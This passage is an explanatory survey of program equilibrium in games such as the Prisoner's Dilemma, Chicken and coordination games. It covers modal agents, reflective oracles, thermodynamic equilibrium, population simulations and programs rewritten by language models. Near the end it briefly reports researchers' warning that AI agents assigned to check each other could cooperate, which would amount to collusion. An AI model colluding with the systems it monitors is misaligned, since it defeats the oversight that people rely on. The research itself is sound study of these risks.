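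Again no division satisfies every pair, even if the programs randomise. Two of the pirates will always expect fewer than seven coins between them, and they can both do better by submitting programs that always propose splitting all ten between themselves. The third pirate's program may read their code, but it cannot stop them, because two matching proposals decide the division.

This rules out ranking divisions by whether a pair would abandon one for another, because the preferences can run in a circle:

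- From 6, 4 and 0 coins, pirates 2 and 3 would both rather move to 0, 6 and 4.
- From there, pirates 1 and 3 would rather move to 4, 0 and 6.
- From there, pirates 1 and 2 would rather move back to 6, 4 and 0.

Mennen finds the example somewhat unfair, since shifting alliances are harder to handle than a shared wish for a better outcome. If all three pirates propose the same division, no single pirate can change the result, so the game has Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. One could reasonably look for an ordering that leads to one of those. This is a weaker aim than reaching a strong Nash equilibrium, but the two are equivalent in two-player games.

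### A dilemma that rewards taking turns

Even the weaker aim may be impossible to achieve. Mennen's result about agents of limited complexity comes from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the lone defector gets 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium, but the players can do better on average if one of them defects. If each player cooperates independently with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 8p − 7p².

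| How the players choose | Each player expects |
|---|---|
| Both submit PrudentBot | 2 |
| Each picks CooperateBot or DefectBot with equal probability | 3.25 |
| Each cooperates with probability 4/7 | about 3.29 |
| Exactly one defects, with equal chances for each | 5 |

To reach 5, the agents must settle which of them defects. They can do so by using what they would do if PA were inconsistent as a signal. Player 1 picks X₁ or X₂ at random, and player 2 picks Y₁ or Y₂:

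- X₁ cooperates if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise defects.
- X₂ defects if PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates.
- Y₁ cooperates if PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects.
- Y₂ cooperates if that same theory proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise defects.

If PA were inconsistent, every search would succeed, so X₁ would cooperate and X₂ would defect. Player 2's agents search in a theory that assumes this inconsistency, so they can tell X₁ from X₂. Y₁ cooperates with X₁ and defects against X₂, and Y₂ does the opposite. PA+1 can formalize this reasoning, and player 1's agent does the opposite of player 2's agent.

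| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| X₂ | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

Each player gets 10 half the time. Mennen proves that, in every game, agents that choose independently can produce any joint probabilities of outcomes in this way. One player draws the outcome at random and encodes the others' actions in what its agent would do if PA, or a somewhat stronger theory, were inconsistent. In the coordination game, this could give each player 1.5, but player 1 could get 2 by submitting an agent that always encodes a match on X.

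The arrangement in the modified dilemma has a similar weakness. X₁ and X₂ both cooperate with DefectBot, so player 2 could submit DefectBot and always get 10. Mennen fixes this with an infinite series of agents of each type, numbered by level, with the four agents above at level 0. An agent at a higher level also defects against any opponent that lower-level agents of the other type on its own side could not exploit. Each player picks its agent's type with a fair coin and picks level n with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ.

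DefectBot now exploits only the level-0 agents, which it meets a tenth of the time. It gets 10 from them and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.9. A more elaborate deviator can exploit one type up to some level n, but then agents of the other type punish it. Its expected payoff is at most 5 − 3.1 × 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 5 as n grows but never reaches it, so each player does best by keeping to the arrangement.

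The series cannot stop. An agent's *rank* measures how deeply it tests its opponent, since an agent may test its opponent only against agents of lower rank than its own. FairBot has rank 0 and PrudentBot has rank 1. Mennen proves that no player can get more than 2 in an equilibrium unless it plays agents of unlimited rank. In outline:

1. Suppose that player 1 gets more than 2 and its agents have a highest rank. Let X be one of those with this rank.
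2. X must average more than 2, and only exploitation pays more than 2, so X exploits some agent Y that player 2 uses.
3. Player 2 can replace Y with an agent that behaves like Y against player 1's other likely agents but tests for X and defects against it. X cannot hide among agents of lower rank, because it behaves differently from each of them in some test.
4. The replacement gets at least 1 against X where Y got 0, and loses arbitrarily little elsewhere. Player 2 therefore gains by switching, so the players were not in equilibrium.

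The result also holds for agents that randomise their actions. The best payoffs add up to 10, which requires exactly one player to defect every time. If an agent acts at random, sometimes both players or neither will defect.

The series is hard to rank mainly because both authors must know their parts in it, and less because it is endless. An ordering could handle the endless levels by putting at the top a short program that draws a level at random and writes out the agent for that level. But the X and Y agents have different roles. If both authors took themselves to be player 1 and chose between X₁ and X₂, each player's expected payoff would be 3.25, no more than if they had picked CooperateBot or DefectBot at random.

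Mennen leaves open whether every game between randomising modal agents has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. He finds this plausible, at least for agents of unlimited rank, but is unsure what it would imply about modal agents as a model of coordination. A commenter doubted that modal agents were worth developing further and preferred logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The theorems rule out particular orderings in particular games. It is suspected, but not proved, that no ordering could meet all four demands across games in general.

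### Ranking by depth of reasoning

Strategies can also be ranked by how many steps ahead they reason about their opponents. *My take on higher-order game theory*, a post by Nisan Stiennon, sorts agents this way. Its main example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both.

| Order | What the agent predicts | What it does in Chicken |
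|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Swerves, because that is the safest action |
| 1 | The opponent's action | Swerves if the opponent goes straight, and goes straight if the opponent swerves |
| 2 | How a first-order opponent will respond | Goes straight, because the opponent will then swerve |

Higher orders can also do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stiennon describes a third-order agent that commits to cooperating with 51% of the probability with which its opponent cooperates. Let player 1 make this commitment, and let player 2 cooperate with probability q. With the payoffs from the original Prisoner's Dilemma:

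- Player 2 expects 1 − q + 2(0.51q) = 1 + 0.02q, so it does best by always cooperating.
- Player 1 then cooperates 51% of the time and expects 1 − 0.51 + 2 = 2.49.
- Player 2 expects 1.02, barely more than its threat point of 1.

When player 1 makes this commitment from one level above its opponent, the outcome is Pareto-optimal and player 1 takes nearly all the gains. But if both players make the commitment, each cooperates with a probability equal to 51% of the other's. Both probabilities must then be zero, so both players defect and get 1.

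A program that predicts more deeply does not always win. In Chicken, a program that always goes straight predicts nothing, but it beats a program that predicts this and swerves as its best reply. Ordering strategies by depth therefore does not rank them by their results, even in the game that best illustrates the ordering.

### Play between equals

Stiennon defines play between agents of the same order. A zeroth-order agent is an action. An agent of order n + 1 takes its belief about the opponent, which is a probability distribution over agents of order n, and returns a distribution over the agents of order n that could succeed it. The two players find beliefs that are consistent with each other, draw successors at random, and repeat until only actions remain.

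When two first-order agents both give best replies, they play a Nash equilibrium. The definition does not determine which one, so it evaluates an agent by its lowest expected payoff over all consistent beliefs. In the coordination game, player 1 gets 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium, so its guarantee is 2/3, which is no more than its threat point.

The post's summary says that second-order agents reach a Pareto optimum when they meet. However, the second-order agent the post defines reaches only a Nash equilibrium against itself, and Stiennon leaves a better one to a future post. The post also does not show that suitable consistent beliefs exist at every order, or that an agent can calculate them.

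If the construction works, it could give the ranking a top entry, since Stiennon expects the hierarchy to end with agents of infinite order. When a reader asked whether one could go a step further, the reply was that infinite-order agents already include any that step would add, as long as every agent is computable. Without that restriction, the levels continue, but agents of the same order may have no equilibrium. Stiennon is reluctant to claim much about infinite order before working out the details.

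*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, an earlier post by Diffractor, explains why the usual way of building such levels favours one player. At the lowest level a player picks an action, and at the next it picks a way of reacting to the opponent's action. Above that, it picks an action based on how the opponent reacts, and so on. If one player is exactly one level above the other, each choice simplifies the next until both have an action, with one player leading and the other following.

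Two players at the same level have no leader. Diffractor considers giving each of them a strategy at two neighbouring levels, so that either could lead, but the actions they work out may then depend on who goes first. Each program could instead work out its opponent's level and go one higher, but two identical programs that try this never finish. With three players, even a clear leader is not enough, because once the leader has chosen, the other two face each other as equals.

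Going up a level can also turn a good policy into a bad one. Diffractor adds an action to the Prisoner's Dilemma that sets off a nuclear weapon, by far the worst result for both players. One program can threaten to use the weapon if its opponent defects, while planning to defect if its opponent cooperates. An opponent that gives in by cooperating gets 0. A program that reasons further refuses to give in, so that nobody gains by threatening it. Nobody gains by threatening DefectBot either, even though it doesn't reason.

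The metathreat hierarchy, which Diffractor credits to Vanessa Kosoy, treats the players as equals from the start. Each pair of strategies determines how likely the players are to move from one pair of lower-level strategies to another. Under suitable conditions, repeated moves lead to a single stable probability distribution over the lower-level pairs. The players draw a pair from this distribution and repeat the process until they reach actions. The method works for any number of players, but they must all see the same random bits. Diffractor reports that little else is known about it.

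A reader proposed a scheme based on proofs instead. Each program searches for proofs in PA that particular outcomes are impossible, then looks up the set of excluded outcomes in a table written by its author to find its action. According to the reader, this always gives each program exactly one action. The scheme needs no leader, but each author still has to choose the table, which is a whole strategy.

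Diffractor also doubts that a program's payoffs belong in the theory at this level, because an agent is just its strategy and its code need not reflect any payoffs. A program that always plays Y could come from a player who prefers Y or from one who has given up on X. An author needs to know what both players want to rank pairs of strategies by whether their outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and the other program's code may not reveal what its player wants.

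## Choosing an equilibrium without a ranking

Authors who cannot agree on a ranking could leave the choice to something outside their programs, such as a device that both programs consult or a trial-and-error process run before the programs meet. They could also discard the equilibria that small mistakes would upset and hope that only one remains.

### A shared oracle

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?" It answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. The program may consult the same oracle, so two programs can each use it to find out what the other will do without running each other forever or searching for proofs.

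The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

If each program uses the oracle to predict the other and plays a best reply, they reach a Nash equilibrium, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. Suppose instead that each program matches the other's probability of cooperating. Any shared probability p from 0 to 1 is then consistent with both programs' code, and each player's expected payoff is 1 + p. Different reflective oracles report different values of p, and the programs cooperate with whatever probability their oracle reports.

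A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that leads the programs to an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among the consistent ones. Here it returns 1 for p, and both programs cooperate. Although neither program contains a list of outcomes, their code determines which outcomes are consistent, and the oracle selects one.

The oracle cannot make up for unsuitable code. If player 1's program copies player 2's probability of cooperating, and player 2's program cooperates slightly less often than player 1's, the only consistent outcome is mutual defection.

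The code also has to suit the game. In one version of Chicken, swerving pays 2, and going straight pays 3 if the other driver swerves and 0 otherwise. A program could go straight with the same probability as its opponent, except that it always goes straight if the opponent swerves with probability above 5/6. If both players use this program, a cooperative oracle selects a 5/6 probability of swerving, and each player expects about 2.08. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each would swerve with probability 2/3 and expect 2. But the 5/6 limit depends on these payoffs, so the programmer would need a different rule for another game.

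### Leaving out the spectators

One oracle has to answer questions about every program that anybody could write. Requiring it to be Pareto-optimal for all the players behind those programs rules nothing out. For example, suppose a jailer watches the Prisoner's Dilemma and wants both prisoners to do badly. The jailer cannot affect the game, but any increase in p makes the jailer worse off. Every value of p is therefore Pareto-optimal for the three of them, and adding a spectator like this has the same effect in any game.

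The remedy determines who takes part in a game from the programs' queries to the oracle. A player consists of two programs, one that chooses the player's action and one that calculates the player's payoff. A player depends on everyone its programs query the oracle about, and on everyone those players depend on. The prisoners depend on each other but not on the jailer, who depends on them.

A change of oracle is a *stratified Pareto improvement* for a player if:

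1. the player becomes better off;
2. nobody the player depends on becomes worse off;
3. the payoffs of everyone who does not depend on the player stay the same.

Raising p meets these conditions for each prisoner, because the conditions allow harm to the jailer. Lowering p does not meet them for the jailer, because it harms the prisoners. An oracle is stratified Pareto-optimal if no such improvement remains for any player, which here requires p to be 1. Without the third condition, an oracle could count as an improvement for the players of one game while harming the players of an unrelated one.

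With infinitely many players, there may still be no oracle that is stratified Pareto-optimal for everyone at once. This happens in one endless chain of players. An oracle is *almost* stratified Pareto-optimal for a group if oracles that are stratified Pareto-optimal for that group come arbitrarily close to it. In the chain, the oracle that meets this weaker condition reports that nobody outputs 1. The oracles that approach it place the first player who outputs 1 further and further along the chain.

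Some oracle is almost stratified Pareto-optimal for all players. The proof starts with a finite group of players and keeps the oracles that are Pareto-optimal for those who depend only on each other. From these, it keeps the ones that are Pareto-optimal for the next set of players, and so on until it has covered the group. A limiting argument then extends the result to all players. The same oracle can be fully stratified Pareto-optimal in every game with finitely many players who ask only about each other, which covers nearly all the games that interest economists.

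Who counts as a participant in a game now depends on which queries the programs make. If one prisoner's program made a needless query about the jailer, the jailer would count as a participant, and every value of p would be optimal again.

In the coordination game, suppose that each program plays whichever action the other is more likely to play, switching quickly but smoothly as that probability passes one half. The consistent outcomes are a match on X, a match on Y, and a fair coin toss by each player, which gives each a payoff of 3/4 on average. A cooperative oracle excludes the coin tosses. But one cooperative oracle selects X and another selects Y, so the players match only because both programs consult the same one. The shared oracle serves the same purpose as a shared list, and strangers are no more likely to share an oracle than a list. An author also cannot write such an oracle into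 a program, because reflective oracles are an idealization that assumes unlimited computing power.

### Making costly mistakes rarer

Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, describes an equilibrium that came out of discussions with Scott Garrabrant and needs no shared device. It starts from players who sometimes make mistakes. In a *thermodynamic equilibrium*, player i plays each action a with this probability:

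exp(uᵢ(a) / Tᵢ) / Zᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is the expected payoff of action a, given what the other players do, Tᵢ is a positive number called the player's temperature, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a high temperature, the player acts almost at random. At a temperature of 0.1, an action whose expected payoff is 1 lower than another's is about 22,000 times less likely. An equilibrium at zero temperature is a limit of these equilibria as every player's temperature falls to zero. Every finite game has at least one. Because each player has its own temperature, the unit of its payoffs doesn't matter.

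An older test, for trembling-hand equilibria, is easier to pass because an equilibrium only has to survive one pattern of small mistakes. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can submit only CooperateBot, DefectBot or FairBot. The equilibrium where both submit DefectBot passes the older test, because DefectBot remains a best choice if players submit CooperateBot by mistake more often than FairBot.

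Thermodynamic equilibrium does not allow that pattern. FairBot does as well as CooperateBot against two of the three programs and gets 1 more against DefectBot, so players submit FairBot more often than CooperateBot. Compared with DefectBot, FairBot gets 1 more against FairBot and 1 less against CooperateBot, so it does better overall because FairBot is the more common opponent of the two. FairBot is therefore the most likely program at every temperature. In the limit, DefectBot disappears and both players cooperate.

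Paul Christiano asked whether thermodynamic equilibrium differs meaningfully from proper equilibrium, an established concept in which a mistake that loses more payoff must be far less likely than one that loses less. Kosoy thought it plausible that the two coincide at zero temperature. Thermodynamic equilibrium is stricter at positive temperatures, and it also extends naturally to games with continuous ranges of strategies.

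In fact the three-program game separates them even at zero temperature. FairBot is always slightly better than CooperateBot, because there is always some chance of meeting DefectBot. Proper equilibrium therefore leaves only FairBot. In thermodynamic equilibrium, that chance shrinks faster than the temperature, so CooperateBot survives:

| Temperature | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
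| 0.1 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 53% | 47% | 0.1% |
| Limit at zero | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The players cooperate under either concept, so the difference has no effect on the outcome here.

When players may submit any program up to a certain length, the test excludes much less. Kosoy considers a program that cooperates with probability p if its opponent's text begins with the same code, and otherwise defects. Two such programs form an equilibrium at zero temperature for any p above 0, even one per cent, because each punishes any departure by defecting, even if the other player departs to cooperate more.

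To get rid of these equilibria, Kosoy applies the test to the metathreat hierarchy, whose strategies react to the strategies one level below. At the first level, a strategy is a rule for answering the opponent's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kosoy expects one kind of rule to survive, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and answers defection with defection, apart from a tiny chance of cooperating. Two players with this rule eventually both cooperate from any starting point because of that tiny chance, and they then continue to cooperate. Without the tiny chance, they could also settle on defection, as the two copying programs could.

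The result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 10, as in Mennen's modified dilemma, two players could average 5 each by letting one of them defect, and both would want to cooperate less often. Kosoy states most of these results as beliefs, without proof, and leaves open whether the equilibria at higher levels are always Pareto-optimal.

In this approach the payoffs replace the ranking, since they determine how rare each mistake is. Two strangers who know the game could do the calculation separately. Kosoy sketches a program that would draw a rule from the resulting distribution, predict its opponent's action and respond. But this works only if the calculation gives a single answer. In the basic coordination game, a player who deviates alone from either match gets 0, so both matches remain at zero temperature and the strangers still have to choose between them.

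### Populations of programs

Equilibrium selection can also happen gradually, as successful programs become more common. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 0 for mutual defection and −1 to a lone cooperator, and otherwise has the payoffs used here. Their eight programs were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run their opponent's code:

- **TitForTatBot** copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot.
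- **DBot** does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- **OBot** cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects against anyone who would cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest, provided that they would cooperate with either CooperateBot or a program that mirrors its opponent.

The equilibria among these programs fall into three groups:

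| Programs in equilibrium | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 1 | 2 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used replicator dynamics to find out which group a population would reach. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived, since they earn the same once everybody cooperates. DupocBot survived in every run, and every fully cooperative equilibrium gives it a share of at least 1/9. Without DupocBot, programs that exploit CooperateBot or TitForTatBot could spread.

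The result changed little when Duclaux and colleagues changed the set of programs. When they added two "trolls", one of which cooperates with every program except DupocBot, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. This troll rewards DefectBot and punishes DupocBot, so DupocBot can become too rare to recover quickly. With two more proof-searching programs added, the figure returned to 100%. These figures assume that short enough proofs of failure do not exist. Assuming that they do exist changes the outcomes of two pairs among the original eight programs, and 95.9% of populations then reached full cooperation. The rest were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

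### Seeing only part of the other program

In a second set of experiments, Duclaux and colleagues limited what the programs could see. Each program received a probability for each possible opponent, higher for those that resembled the real one. One version measured resemblance by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. Another compared the structure of the programs' code. The level of transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

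The programs also had a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.8 to opponents with which it would cooperate. The table shows, to the nearest hundredth, the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed.

| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
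| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below them, no population did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, for instance, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and every one cooperated at 0.48. The exceptions below the thresholds were in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled among four programs, with mutual cooperation about a fifth of the time. These thresholds again depend on the assumption that short proofs of failure do not exist. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation also appears in some separate ranges of lower transparency.

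Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning about AI agents whose job is to check each other, since mutual cooperation between those agents would mean collusion.

In these populations, past success takes the place of a ranking. A program in a single encounter with a stranger has no such history, although its author could learn from the simulations and submit DupocBot. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation is the obvious goal, but the coordination game has no such obvious goal. Suppose a population contains two programs, one that always plays its own player's favourite and one that always plays the other player's. The first earns more than the second when it is rare and less when it is common, so its share settles at 2/3. Each player then has an expected payoff of 2/3, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. Evolution has selected an equilibrium, but both players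 do worse in it than in either match.

### Language models that rewrite programs

Programs can adapt faster if something reads the opponent's code and writes a reply. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses o4-mini, an OpenAI language model, to do this. Starting with two programs, the model alternates between them, rewriting each to do as well as possible against the other. It revises each rewrite using error reports and the results of test games. After a fixed number of rounds, the method returns the pair of programs that had the highest total payoff.

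The researchers tested the method on three coordination games in which both players always get the same payoff. The hardest to coordinate on is probably the Climbing Game, with these payoffs to each player:

| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action | Player 2: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1: second action | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Player 1: third action | 0 | 6 | 5 |

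The best outcome gives each player 11, but a player who aims for it gets −30 if the other plays the second action. It is also an equilibrium for both to play the second action, which gives them 7 each. The programs reached the best outcome immediately. They did the same in a simpler game, where the best outcome gives each player 3. In the third game, two outcomes give each player 10, and the programs settled on one of them within one update.

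The method did less well on a longer task, in which two agents move around a grid and must pick up food together. Some runs came close to the best known score, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later rounds. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not yet stable on this task.

Two features of the method help select an equilibrium, as a ranking would. Taking turns breaks ties, because the second program can match the first. The method then chooses the pair with the highest total payoff, which amounts to ranking pairs by the sum rule from bargaining theory. That rule causes no problem when both players get the same payoff, but in other games its choice depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. In the coordination game used throughout, both matches have a total payoff of 3, so which one the players get would probably depend on the initial programs.

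The finished programs may be of little use against an unfamiliar opponent. In Lin and colleagues' Climbing Game example, both programs always play the first action and ignore their opponent. They work well together because the model took each program into account when writing the other, but either would lose 30 against an opponent that played the second action.

A player could instead have the language model write a program during the encounter, after reading the stranger's. This works if the stranger's program is already final. If both players do this at the same time, they can fail to coordinate indefinitely. Suppose that in the coordination game player 1's program plays X and player 2's plays Y. Each model rewrites its program to match the other, so player 1's now plays Y and player 2's plays X, and the next revision switches them back.
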